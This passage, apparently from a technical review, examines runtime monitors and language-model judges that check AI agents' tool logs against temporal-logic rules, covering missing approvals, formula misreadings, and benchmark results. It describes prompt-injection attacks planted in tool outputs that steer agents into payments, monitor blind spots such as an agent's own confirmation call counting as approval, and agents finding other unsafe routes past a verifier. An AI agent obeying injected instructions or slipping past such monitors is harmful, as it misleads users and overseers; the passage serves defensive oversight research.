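The main problem is that the logs almost never contain an approval. Kekatos and colleagues found none in 6,899 AgentDojo runs, six in the 483 STAC chains and two in the 571 R-Judge records. A monitor reports a violation of the money rule when

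*pay* ∧ ¬once *approve*.

If *approve* is never true, the second part always holds, so the formula reduces to *pay*. The monitor then flags every payment, as a list of risky tool names would. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where normal work also involves payments, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of normal runs.

Even the few recorded approvals can mislead. STAC's chain 395 is an attack, but MonPoly reports no violation because the agent's own call to a tool named *confirm_for_deletion* counts as approval. By Ferrando's standard, someone would first have to establish that the tool obtained a person's consent.

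All three collections record the order of calls but no clock times, so no monitor can use them to check a rule such as "consent within the last 24 hours". Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to try such rules. In one, MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after consent and rejected the same export 48 hours after it. This confirms that the formula works as intended but doesn't show whether it would catch violations in practice.

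The 23.6% detection rate that Kekatos and colleagues report on R-Judge seems to reflect their use of five general rules applied to tool names more than a limit on fixed tests. They attribute the low rate to records that are harmful because of what a text means, and they expect other rule-based checkers to do no better. But Xiao and colleagues, also using fixed tests, report 87.0% recall and 97.0% precision on the same 571 records. They derived their rules from R-Judge's own list of risk types, and ContrAgent's tests can examine arguments, results and messages as well as tool names. Rules fitted so closely to one collection may do worse elsewhere.

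### Why the approvals are missing

A user can approve a proposal only after the agent has made it. Each AgentDojo run has exactly one user message, at the start, so it cannot contain an approval, however accurate the labelling is.

STAC has 2.61 user messages per chain on average. When the researchers searched the messages instead of the tool names, the number of chains with approval language rose from 6 to 70, or to 39 under a stricter definition. But the approval came before the harmful step in only three chains.

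For comparison, they searched 1,980 recorded runs from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing any data. In 52.5% of the runs, the user gave explicit permission before such a change, so approvals are common in logs when the task requires them. However, none of τ-bench's 26 tools is an approval tool, so *Call* would miss all of these approvals. At a refund desk, code could likewise recognise a refund from the tool call, but recognising the customer's or manager's consent would require something that can read the conversation.

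When the logs contain the relevant history, temporal rules become more selective. One refined rule flags a bank transfer only if the payee has never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. Flagging every unapproved payment raised alarms on 44.0% of normal banking runs and detected 79.2% of successful attacks, while the refined rule raised alarms on 24.0% and detected 70.0%. These alarm rates come from only 25 normal runs. Across 700 normal banking runs by many models, the refinement removed 75 alarms. It could not have added any, since it flags a subset of the same payments, so the size of the reduction matters more than the very small p-value that Kekatos and colleagues report.

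### A log that temporal rules can use

Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for every recorded event. Grouped by use, they are:

| Fields | What a rule can then check |
|---|---|
| *timestamp*, *session_id* | time limits, and whether events belong to the same session |
| *actor*, *tool*, *action*, *object*, *recipient* | who did what, to which item and for whom |
| *approval_id* | which approval covers which action |
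| *state_before*, *state_after* | what the action changed |
| *source*, *trust_domain* | where a recorded fact came from |

The collections they examined record the tool and the action, and some of the objects and recipients. The software that runs an agent has all twelve values when it calls a tool, so recording them would add little work. The last pair is important because outsiders can write some of a log's content, so a monitor must verify the origin of a recorded fact before relying on it.

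For the refund desk, *object* and *approval_id* would distinguish an approval for order 17 from one for order 18. The two state fields would distinguish the failed payment at step 3 from the completed one at step 5. The end-of-session version of rule C would still need a separate record that the session closed, because a session number only groups events.

The fields also can't contain events that never happened, so a column for approvals stays empty if the agent never asks for approval. Kekatos and colleagues therefore suggest that the most useful new collection would combine τ-bench's conversations, in which users can give or refuse permission, with AgentDojo's record of which attacks succeeded.

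## Whether people can read the rule and the witness

Even with correct labels and a complete log, someone still has to read the witness. For the duplicate refund, it contains two recorded steps, the formula □¬refund ∧ B and the word "False". Alamdari and colleagues describe residual formulas as human-readable and the witnesses as interpretable. "Interpretable" can mean three different things here:

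- The witness is faithful, meaning that it records how the monitor actually reached its verdict.
- A trained reader can follow it.
- An ordinary operator, such as a supervisor at the refund desk, can act on it.

The formulas in a TRAC witness are faithful because TRAC used them to compute the verdict, rather than writing them afterwards as an explanation. This applies only to the logic, so if a language model labelled step 3 *refund*, the witness contains the label but not the model's reasons for it. A faithful witness can also be incomplete, as when TRAC leaves out the steps at which nobody approved a refund.

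Neither Alamdari and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues report testing whether readers can follow the witness or act on it. The closest evidence comes from two studies of people working with temporal formulas, but neither showed participants a monitor's witness.

### Checking a rule before approving it

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 adults, some from the general public and some from formal-methods research groups. The formulas were written in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical comparisons to the operators of LTL. Each participant saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, together with a formula that constrained the blue team's plans. The participant then had to decide whether the formula was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied it would win the game, whether some plan could satisfy it and still lose, or whether no plan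 could satisfy it.

Participants answered an average of 13.6 of 30 questions correctly (45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points), even though they earned 67 cents for each correct answer. Half of the formulas in the question pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually recognised valid formulas, but they were wrong more often than right about formulas that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A manager who reviews rule A ("no refund until approval") could make the same mistake. The manager might imagine an approval followed by a refund, see that the rule allows it, and sign off without noticing that the rule also allows ten refunds after one approval.

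Participants who rated themselves as more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 most familiar participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a company could not rely on a reviewer's confidence to decide which rules need a second look.

These results apply more to people who approve rules than to people who read alarms. A reviewer approving a rule must consider every session the rule allows, while someone reading an alarm considers only the session in the witness. The game was also new to all the participants, whereas a supervisor knows the refund process well.

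Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people can interpret temporal-logic specifications. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

### Common misreadings of LTL

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied LTL itself. They collected questions from 90 students in a logic course, then gave the most revealing ones to 57 later students, 29 researchers who knew LTL, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. There were three tasks:

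- **Writing a formula from an English sentence.** Both later groups of students got 47% wrong, and the researchers got 28% wrong.
- **Putting a formula into English.** The students got 23% and 24% wrong, and the researchers 15%.
- **Deciding whether a short trace satisfies a formula.** Greenman and colleagues identified a misconception behind 64 of 513 answers from the 57 students, and behind 4 of the researchers' 116.

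The trace task is the most similar to checking a witness, and people did best on it. This is encouraging for trained readers, although each trace had only four states and a fifth that repeated forever. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people had more trouble recognising traces that broke the formula, which is the kind an auditor has to recognise when checking a witness for a violation. In one group, correct answers to those questions did not significantly outnumber wrong ones.

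Many of the mistakes involved "until". When translating formulas into English, about half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 treated the ordinary "until" as the weak "until", which allows the awaited event never to happen. In the writing task, the most common mistake was leaving out "always".

### Rule C without its "always"

Rule C, "every refund is eventually confirmed", is □(refund → ◇confirm). If the author forgets the "always", the formula becomes refund → ◇confirm, which sounds almost the same in English. But without "always", a formula applies only to the first step of the trace. At step 1 of the refund session, progression gives

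prg(¬refund ∨ ◇confirm, ∅) = True ∨ ◇confirm = True.

| Step | What holds | Rule C | Rule C without "always" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | C | True |
| 2 | approve | C | True |
| 3 | refund | ◇confirm ∧ C | True |
| 4 | nothing | ◇confirm ∧ C | True |
| 5 | refund | ◇confirm ∧ C | True |
| 6 | nothing; the session ends | ◇confirm ∧ C | True |

The monitor reports "satisfied" at step 1 and does not flag either unconfirmed refund. Its witness is correct and sufficient, and a second program replaying it would reach the same verdict. The only sign that something is wrong is that the monitor settled the rule before anything relevant had happened. Engineers use vacuity checks to find rules that hold for such trivial reasons, but Greenman and colleagues point out that a formula can pass these checks and still not mean what its author intended.

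TRAC with Reset would hide this mistake, because each reset makes the monitor check refund → ◇confirm again, as if the rule included the missing "always". At step 3, the refund would then create the obligation ◇confirm. An engineer who tested the rule with resets and then ran it in base TRAC would lose these repeated checks without warning.

Researchers make subtler mistakes too. Greenman and colleagues asked for a formula meaning that a light is on in exactly one state. Four of the researchers' answers treated "eventually" as if it referred to the first time the light came on. At the refund desk, the same mistake would turn "exactly one refund" into

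◇(refund ∧ ○□¬refund),

which requires only that some refund be the last. The session with refunds at steps 3 and 5 satisfies this formula as long as no refund follows.

### Putting formulas into plain English

Siu and colleagues presented each formula as symbols, indented English text, or a decision tree. Participants tended to prefer the text but were not significantly more accurate with it, which suggests that the main difficulty is working out what a rule allows rather than remembering the symbols. An earlier study they cite, on the specification language Z, is consistent with this. Students in a formal-methods class interpreted the symbols correctly 89% of the time but incomplete operations only 63% of the time.

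The text in the experiment followed the structure of the formula closely. A program can produce such text from templates, with a fixed phrase for each operator. The result is faithful, because the same formula always produces the same words. But a literal translation can mislead:

| Formula | Literal translation | What a reader may think |
|---|---|---|
| □¬refund ∧ B | "No refund from now on, and at most one refund" | one more refund is allowed |
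| ◇confirm ∧ C | "A confirmation now or later, and a confirmation after every refund" | the customer is owed two messages |
| ¬refund W approve | "No refund until an approval" | an approval has to come |

Better simplification would fix the first translation by removing the redundant B. The last translation needs a longer sentence, such as "No refund may be issued before an approval, and if no approval comes, no refund may be issued at all."

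Familiar words can also cause new mistakes. Greenman and colleagues taught some of their students with Electrum, a language whose LTL operators are English words. Its word for "next" was *after*, and some students wrote "Red after not Red", as they would in English, to mean that one state follows another. Electrum accepted this as a valid formula with a different meaning. The researchers renamed the operator *next_state* in their course, and the designers of the related language Alloy agreed to change the syntax so that such a line would cause an error.

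For a short rule, someone who knows the business can write a sentence for each residual. Rule B needs only three, such as "One refund so far, so the assistant may not issue another". An operator could act on these sentences without knowing any logic, if whoever wrote them matched each one to the right residual. ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, does something similar. When it blocks a call, it returns the contract's name, a short explanation and, where possible, the next action to take, such as calling *check_policy* before issuing a refund. These messages are for the agent, but a supervisor could use them too.

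A language model can produce more natural English than a template and handle formulas that nobody anticipated. However, its text is not the record the monitor used to reach its verdict. After step 3, for example, a model might translate ◇confirm ∧ C as "the assistant failed to confirm the refund", although the rule is still open and the confirmation may still be sent. An operator who trusted that sentence might send the customer a second message. Keeping the formula and the template text beside the paraphrase would let a trained reader check the paraphrase, but would not help an operator who reads only the paraphrase.

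### From a written policy to a formula

Most policies start as ordinary prose, so someone has to translate them into formulas. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for agents, and concluded that this translation is the bottleneck. Language models usually get the syntax right, but on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of their translations had the right meaning.

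That benchmark used the Planning Domain Definition Language, which describes actions and goals for planning programs, so its figures do not apply directly to temporal logic. A rule such as "no refund until approval" is much shorter than a full planning problem and may be easier to translate. The evidence is also weak, since Dantas and colleagues gave seven of their nine main findings the lowest certainty rating, and each finding rests on only one or two studies. Translating by hand is not safe either, since researchers who knew LTL got 28% of short sentences wrong.

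In ContrAgent, a language model first drafts a formula with placeholders in place of propositions. Ordinary code then replaces each placeholder with one of ContrAgent's existing tests, such as *Call* or *Cnt*, so the model cannot introduce a proposition that the monitor cannot check. Finally, ContrAgent translates the formula back into English for a person to review. Xiao and colleagues do not report how often the drafts or the back-translations are correct, and they leave fully automatic formalisation to future work.

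Back-translation would catch a formula with the wrong tool or the wrong limit, but it can miss an ambiguity that was already in the English. Suppose the policy is "no refund until approval" and the model writes ¬refund U approve, with the ordinary until. The back-translation may well repeat the policy word for word, so the reviewer sees a perfect match even though the formula also requires that approval eventually happen.

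Both meanings of "until" appear in the ContrAgent paper. In one example, the contract requires an approval to occur and forbids refunds before it. In another, the formula for "refund only after a policy check" also accepts a session with no refund and no check. Either meaning could be right, but a reviewer who sees only "until" cannot tell which one the monitor will enforce. Reviewers also have to confirm that a rule is acceptable, and participants in the capture-the-flag study approved too often on that kind of task.

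In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando warns against taking model-written specifications at face value. He also lists as an open problem how to design a review process that supports engineers' reasoning instead of obscuring it.

### Asking about cases instead of formulas

One way to avoid the ambiguity is to ask the policy's owner about a concrete session:

*A customer asks about opening hours and leaves. Nobody approves anything, and the assistant issues no refund. Did the assistant break the rule?*

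"Yes" means the ordinary until, and "no" means the weak until. The owner does not have to read either formula. A program can find such a question by searching for a trace that satisfies one candidate formula and breaks the other. The search can take a lot of computation in the worst case, but the formulas are usually short and the search happens before the run.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) presents a full method along these lines. A teacher who knows the intended rule labels traces and answers questions in ordinary language, and the program infers a formula in LTL for finite traces. The method assumes a limit on the formula's size. Its developers have not yet studied it with human users or with teachers who sometimes give wrong labels.

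Siu and colleagues suggest asking reviewers which of several formulas is right, instead of whether a single formula is right, because people tend to answer yes to the latter. They also suggest showing example runs beside each rule. A monitor's witnesses could supply these examples, especially if they include the steps at which a required event was missing.

Questions about cases can reveal only differences that the vocabulary can express. If the propositions don't include order numbers, for example, the program can't generate a question about whether each order needs its own approval.

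### Rules that miss their intent

A formula can match the written policy exactly and still differ from what the company wanted. Suppose the refund desk meant that every refund needs its own approval, but wrote only "no refund until approval". The approval at step 2 then satisfies rule A permanently. The witness is precise, and the verdict is correct for the rule as written. A careful reader might notice that the residual is already True and ask why later refunds can't break the rule, but only if someone reads the witnesses for favourable verdicts.

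Some requirements lose part of their meaning in any formula. One rule that Alamdari and colleagues suggest for customer service is to greet the customer warmly and give an identification number before continuing the conversation. Temporal logic can express the order of these events, but whether a greeting is warm depends entirely on the labelling function. A simple labeller would count the same cheerful opening sentence as warm in every session, even when the customer is closing a dead relative's account.

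Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn of a "Formalism Trap", in which a formal rule fails to capture the full complexity of a social concept. They also point out that a set of formulas reflects choices about what to monitor and whose interests come first. At the refund desk, rules A and B protect the company from paying wrongly. Rule C protects the customer, but only after a refund. None of the three requires the assistant to pay a refund that the company owes, so an assistant that refused every request would never break a rule.

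In principle, such omissions are easier to challenge in explicit rules than in a vague promise that the system is fair, because a regulator or consumer group can examine the rules. But they would have to notice what the rules allow, which most participants in the capture-the-flag study failed to do.

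## Symbolic monitors compared with language-model judges

A language-model judge reads a log and decides whether the agent followed the rules. Like a symbolic monitor, it can name the broken rule and the step. Alamdari and colleagues instructed each judge they tested to go through a log action by action and mark every action as compliant or as a violation of a numbered rule. For the refund session, a good judge and a monitor would both report that the action at step 5 violates rule B ("at most one refund"). Unlike a monitor, the judge needs no formulas or labelling function, and it can apply a rule such as "greet the customer warmly" directly.

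The comparison therefore depends on how often each method is right and whether its stated reason is what produced the verdict.

### Stated reasons and operative reasons

The TRAC experiments required judges to name the rule but not to give reasons. A different prompt could ask for both, and the judge might reply, "Rule B, because the assistant issued refunds at steps 3 and 5." This is a stated reason, which may differ from the operative reason, meaning whatever produced the verdict.

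A symbolic monitor computes its verdict from the formulas it reports, so its stated reason for the verdict is the actual reason, at least for the logic.

A judge generates both the verdict and the reason as text. If it writes the verdict first, the written reason cannot have produced it. If it writes the reason first, the verdict may depend on that reason, but something else in the log, such as an angry message from the customer, may also have led the judge to write "violation". The stated reason could still be true, and an auditor can confirm from the log that there were two refunds.

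A true reason may be all an auditor needs for a single verdict, but the reason that actually led the judge to its verdict matters more for predicting what it will do next. A judge that reacts to angry customers will miss duplicate refunds in polite sessions, however good its explanations are. An auditor can check for this by deleting the refund at step 3 from the log and running the judge again several times. If it still reports a violation of rule B, it did not rely on that refund.

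The distinction matters in practice when someone must answer for a decision. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors for agents that assist military staff. It requires every refusal to include the obligation behind it and the evidence that produced it, because an operator who accepts or overrides the refusal becomes responsible for the outcome.

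A monitor whose labels come from a language model still depends on judgements that nobody can fully inspect. However, each judgement answers a small question, such as whether a message approves a refund, which a person can usually answer by reading a few lines of the log.

### Auditing logs against known rules

Alamdari and colleagues collected logs from several language-model agents in three environments: the delivery task, with 27 rules, the cooking game, with 4, and ScienceWorld, with 5. They told the agents the rules in advance, but the agents could still break them. The researchers then compared four ways of auditing the same logs:

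- A judge received the log and the rules in English.
- A judge also received one to three examples of compliance or violation for each rule.
- A judge received the examples and, for every step, the propositions that were true according to a program with access to the environment's state.
- TRAC with Reset checked the rules as formulas, and a language model supplied only the labels.

Alamdari and colleagues measured each method over 40 runs by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported results that are correct) with recall (the share of correct results that the method reports). TRAC consistently scored highest. Even with a small labelling model, it matched or beat the largest models used as judges. The scores are published only as charts, without a table of values, so the size of the lead is hard to state exactly.

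The result is surprising for the delivery task, where the labelling models got more than a fifth of the labels wrong. Part of the explanation may be that many wrong labels don't change the verdict, and that a reset lets the monitor recover from one that does.

Small models are also cheaper per call, which Alamdari and colleagues present as an advantage for companies that can't afford frontier models (the most capable ones available). The saving depends on the log, though, because TRAC needs at least one labelling call per step, whereas the judge reads the whole log in a single call.

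Perfect labels did not reliably improve the judges' scores. Alamdari and colleagues conclude that judges have trouble with patterns over time, not only with recognising events. This is plausible, but the judges' instructions may also have contributed to the result. They told the judge to use only the current action, past actions, and the labels *for the current step*. TRAC has no such restriction, because the residual formula carries forward whatever matters from earlier labels. Suppose the payment at step 3 failed and the list of actions shows only that the assistant requested a refund. The label for step 3 would show that no money moved, but a judge following its instructions could not use that label at step 5.

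### An answer key from the same algorithm

The answer key in this experiment came from running TRAC with Reset on perfect labels. This favours TRAC wherever a reset changes the meaning of a rule, because the monitor's output and the answer key then contain the same error. One possible case is the limit of one loading per package, where a third loading can count as compliant.

The seven delivery-order rules are another example. One of them requires the agent to deliver package 2 before package 1. If the proposition for a delivery is true only at the step when the delivery happens, delivering package 2 triggers a reset, and the later delivery of package 1 counts as a violation even though the agent kept to the order. A judge that correctly called the agent compliant would be scored as wrong. This doesn't happen if the proposition stays true once a package has arrived, so the problem depends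 on how the researchers encoded deliveries.

The scoring gives credit for reporting that a rule is satisfied as well as for reporting a violation, but the judge can output only "compliant" or "violation". "Compliant" covers both a satisfied rule and one that is still open.

None of this makes it likely that the judges were better than TRAC. TRAC also led in the cooking game and ScienceWorld, where resets should do little harm because the rules mostly forbid an action or require a particular next action. A hand-checked answer key would still be better evidence of the lead's size.

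### Where judges lose track

To find out what makes temporal rules difficult for judges, Alamdari and colleagues also generated artificial logs. Each step describes a random animal, shape, colour and number, for example a red oval numbered 19 next to a deer. These events are trivial to recognise, and because they are random, a model can't guess the next one from experience, as it could guess that a payment follows an invoice. The model reads a complete log and answers whether it satisfies the rule. Half of the logs do, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

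The simple rule is ◇(A ∧ ○◇B), which means that A happens and B happens at some later step. The complex rule is a tree of such requirements. At each of four levels, either of two events can come next, which gives 16 acceptable sequences that all end with the same event. The researchers varied three things:

| What varied | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between the relevant events, from 1 to 1,000 | smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 and fell almost to guessing, while frontier models stayed accurate | frontier models also declined, and smaller models fell to guessing |
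| Rules to check at once, from 1 to 20 | smaller models declined noticeably | frontier models also declined |
| Number of things described at each step | smaller models declined, while frontier models stayed accurate | frontier models also declined |

Some of these factors changed together. A longer gap required a longer log, so the gap test does not separate the effect of distance from that of length. In the test with several complex rules, the typical gap was about 23 steps for one rule, 117 for five, 91 for ten and 40 for twenty. Longer gaps could therefore explain part of a drop in accuracy between one rule and five, but not a drop between five and twenty, where the gaps became shorter.

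Rewording the rules did not reliably help the language-model judges. Alamdari and colleagues tried seven rule patterns, each written in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula. One informal version was that after a square, a fox should not appear until a circle appears. The answer key used the ordinary "until", which requires a circle to appear eventually, but a judge could reasonably have read the sentence as the weak "until", which doesn't require one.

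The researchers did not run TRAC on the artificial logs because, they said, it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct. This is true of its definite verdicts. But on a log where A never occurs, base TRAC would give no definite verdict on the simple rule, whereas the judge had to answer that the log did not satisfy it.

These experiments used only models from 2025 or earlier, so the results do not measure how well models from 2026 judge temporal rules. The best models in the study handled the simple rule across a gap of 1,000 steps, and rules A and B at the refund desk are not much more complicated. A newer model may start to fail only with longer logs, more rules or more deeply nested rules.

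The judges also had no tools. A judge that could write and run a short program would count refunds exactly, however long the log. It would then be relying on a symbolic check that it wrote, and an auditor could keep the program and rerun it.

### Blocking an agent's calls during a task

An auditor's mistake produces a wrong report, but a mistake by a monitor that blocks actions can also stop legitimate work. Xiao and colleagues measured both success and safety with SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including a bank, a hotel and a library, each with a written operating procedure. *Success* is the share of requests permitted by the procedure that the agent completes, and *safety* is the share of forbidden requests that it doesn't carry out.

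The results below use Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and 40 tasks per domain. Each pair gives success and then safety, in percent.

| Method | Mean over domains | Tasks with 1 or 2 constraints | Tasks with 10 or more | Median extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91 / 32 | 93 / 79 | 100 / 0 | none |
| Procedure in the agent's prompt | 64 / 94 | 87 / 100 | 18 / 84 | 0.905 s |
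| A second model judges every call | 24 / 98 | 68 / 100 | 6 / 96 | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90 / 98 | 78 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 0.135 s |

The judge was as safe as ContrAgent, but it also blocked most of the legitimate work because it often misclassified permitted actions. ContrAgent's advantage grew with the length of the procedure. On tasks with one or two constraints, putting the procedure in the prompt worked better, with 87% success against ContrAgent's 78% and equal safety.

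ContrAgent's results were also more stable. Over three trials, its scores within a domain varied by at most 0.4 percentage points, compared with 2 to 4 points for the methods that relied on a model. With a weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell from 94% to 45% under prompting but stayed at 98% under ContrAgent. Task success under ContrAgent fell from 90% to 68%, because a monitor can stop a weak agent from breaking a rule but can't make it finish the task.

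The comparison is limited evidence about judges in general, partly because it includes only one. SOPBench also supplies its procedures in a structured form, which Xiao and colleagues compiled into contracts, so the test leaves out much of the difficulty of turning ordinary prose into formulas. Xiao and Liu list Sponsio Labs as an affiliation, and their implementation grew out of that company's open-source runtime, so independent replication would be valuable.

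ContrAgent did less well in a separate test on recorded SOPBench runs, where it detected 75.1% of 5,435 unsafe runs. Correcting the most influential label raised this only to 75.4%, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that the contracts did not cover the remaining cases. Among recorded runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent in the live test, ContrAgent detected 54.7% of 95 unsafe runs. The recorded and live tests used different runs, but the gap is a reason not to assume that the contracts would catch 98% of all violations. ContrAgent raised few false alarms, flagging fewer than 1% of the safe recorded runs for 19 of the 23 models.

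Blocking unsafe actions doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-bench in which a verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. SOPBench's two averages come from different tasks, so neither gives the share of tasks that ended both safely and correctly.

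### Unsafe records and injected instructions

Xiao and colleagues report that ContrAgent averaged an F1 score of 91.8% on R-Judge's safe and unsafe agent records, compared with 74.4% for GPT-4o as a judge and about 89% for people. But AgentAuditor, a judge that uses a Gemini 2 model that can look up similar past cases, scored higher than ContrAgent. According to Xiao and colleagues, the records that ContrAgent missed were harmful because of what a text meant, and a judge can at least read those texts.

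The researchers replayed recorded AgentDojo runs in which an attacker had planted instructions in the data that the agent's tools returned, such as an email or a search result. ContrAgent treats a value as untrusted if it appears in a tool's output and the user never mentioned it. It blocks a call with outside effects, such as a payment, if the recipient is untrusted and is not on the task's list of legitimate recipients. Across 22 models, this reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%.

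The list of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's own reference solution for each task. This matters when, for example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice in the inbox. The supplier's account number appears only in the email, so it is untrusted by ContrAgent's definition, just like an attacker's account number in another email. The reference solution identifies the real supplier, but a company would have to get this information elsewhere, such as from a register of approved suppliers.

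The GPT-4o results compare ContrAgent with other defences. Only ContrAgent's two rows come from the replay, and the attack rates in the other rows are AgentDojo's published numbers.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Attack-free tasks completed | Extra time per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 72.6% | none |
| ContrAgent, with rules written without knowledge of the attacks | 11.1% | 71.8% | 0.16 ms |
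| A classifier that detects planted instructions | 7.95% | 41.9% | about 50 ms |
| A language model that removes unneeded tools | 6.84% | 71.8% | about 500 ms |
| ContrAgent, with rules learned from the attacks | 0.79% | 72.6% | 0.16 ms |

Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the last row is not a fair test, because they learned the rules from the same attacks they used for scoring. In the other rows, the language-model filter stopped more attacks than ContrAgent and completed just as many tasks, but ContrAgent was faster. The filter doesn't check rules, so we can't learn much about judges from this comparison, but it is a case of a model-based defence doing better than a symbolic one.

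The replay stops at the first blocked call and counts the attack as defeated and the task as failed, so it can't show whether the agent would have recovered or tried another unsafe action. Of the attacks that ContrAgent missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call. Some only distracted the agent, and others made it give a harmful answer in its reply. In the other 18%, the attacker steered the agent into a call whose arguments were all legitimate values.

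### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Other research tests whether a judge can find the step that made an agent fail its task. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced the Who&When dataset of 184 annotated failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. They call a mistake decisive if replacing it with a correct action, and adjusting the later actions to match, would turn the failure into a success. When several mistakes qualify, they use the earliest.

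Researchers tried three ways of having a judge find the mistake in a log: showing it the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time until it reported a mistake, and having it repeatedly choose the half of the log that contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the responsible agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On logs from Magentic-One, a carefully hand-built system, the best method found the right step only 8.77% of the time. Naming the agent is easier because one agent may act many times in a run, so a judge can pick the right agent but the wrong step (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026).

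*TRAIL* (2025) reports similar difficulty on 148 long, human-annotated logs, where the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that these logs contain 841 marked errors, or between five and six per log, so the task is to find several errors, not just the decisive one.

Newer results are better but still low. In *FALAT* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 found the exact step in 38.8% of failures from automatically generated systems and 18.9% of failures from hand-crafted ones. The FALAT method guides the search by tracing which steps depend on which, and it raised the best figures to 46.0% and 29.1%. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found that GPT-5.1, a more recent model, did not consistently improve accuracy. It often picked a later step in the same chain of events, such as the one where the agent submitted a wrong answer, instead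 of the step where the agent first went wrong.

Some of these errors reflect uncertainty about the right answer. Who&When's annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, labelling 170 failed runs with the first failure from which the agents never recover. In one run that appears in both datasets, the agents recovered from the mistake marked in Who&When by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. The run became unrecoverable only later, after an agent invented a file path. A judge that named this later step would be marked wrong under the Who&When labels but correct under those of *AgentRx*.

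The low scores do not show that a symbolic monitor would do better, because a monitor detects broken rules, and a run can fail its task without breaking any. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes part of failure diagnosis as finding the point at which failure became inevitable. A bad prefix marks such a point for a written rule, but not for the task as a whole. In the AgentRx runs, failure to follow instructions or an agreed plan was the main cause in only 18% to 33% of cases, depending on the source of the runs. Misreading a tool's output was about as common or more so.

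Even when a rule is broken, the monitor and the annotator can identify different steps. If the assistant wrongly concludes at step 4 that the first refund failed and pays again at step 5, an annotator would probably mark step 4 as the decisive mistake. A monitor for rule B would correctly report step 5 but score zero on this example.

### Dividing the work between a model and a logic

TRAC combines the two approaches when a language model supplies its labels. *RvLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division for rules without a temporal part. Its main example is a Singapore law that forbids chewing gum on railway premises. A language model identifies who in a story is on a train and who is chewing gum, and a logical procedure applies the rule. Adding RvLLM to various models increased the share of violations they detected by between 15.7% and 50.2%. These figures do not show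 how many false alarms came with the improvement.

RvLLM also allows a fact to be "unknown". If a story says that Alex is chewing gum but mentions a stranger only in passing, RvLLM doesn't infer that the stranger isn't chewing gum, whereas TRAC would treat the missing proposition as false.

AgentRx reverses the order and puts the judge last. Barke and colleagues have a language model write constraints from the tools' specifications, the company's policy and the run so far. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a test that the step must pass. In one example, an agent looks up a product and tells the customer that 11 T-shirt options are available. The test counts the options in the tool's response and shows that 11 is wrong. Code runs tests like this, and a language model handles those that depend on meaning. Every failed test is logged with its step number and evidence, and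 a judge then reads the log and the run to choose the decisive step.

Barke and colleagues report that this improved the accuracy of finding the step by 75% on average over earlier methods. By contrast, perfect labels did not reliably help TRAC's judges. This may be because a judge given a list of true propositions still has to work out which rules they break, whereas a log of violations lists the broken rules directly. The tasks and models also differ, so this explanation needs a direct test.

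The judge in AgentRx may override the log if the context suggests that a violation doesn't matter. This is sensible because a language model wrote the constraints, and some of them will be wrong. But it also means that the log is evidence for the judge's final answer and not necessarily the reason for it. An auditor can recount the T-shirts and confirm that the agent gave the wrong number, but this doesn't show why the judge chose that step over another. A company that uses such a system to decide whether its agent broke a rule should store each test result separately from the judge's decision. If the two disagree, a reviewer can then rerun the test before deciding whether the judge had a good reason to override the result.

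## What the rule name and witness add to a pass or fail signal

A monitor that checks the refund desk's rules and reports only "pass" or "fail" would catch the same violations as one that also reports the rule name and witness. The rule name and witness are therefore useful only if they let someone do something that a bare "fail" would not. The most likely users are developers measuring an agent's behaviour, the agent itself when correcting a mistake, engineers looking for the cause of a failure, and auditors reviewing the record later.

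### Measuring how agents break procedure

In τ²-bench, a collection of customer-service conversations, a run passes if the company's database ends in the right state, regardless of what the agent did on the way. Xiao and colleagues checked 4,464 recorded runs against 37 rules from the written policies. Each model attempted each task four times. In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of tasks on which all four attempts passed, and the second is the percentage on which all four passed without breaking any rules.

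| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 59.6 / 0 | 36.0 / 0 | 25.4 / 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6 / 46.5 | 40.0 / 28.0 | 19.3 / 12.3 |
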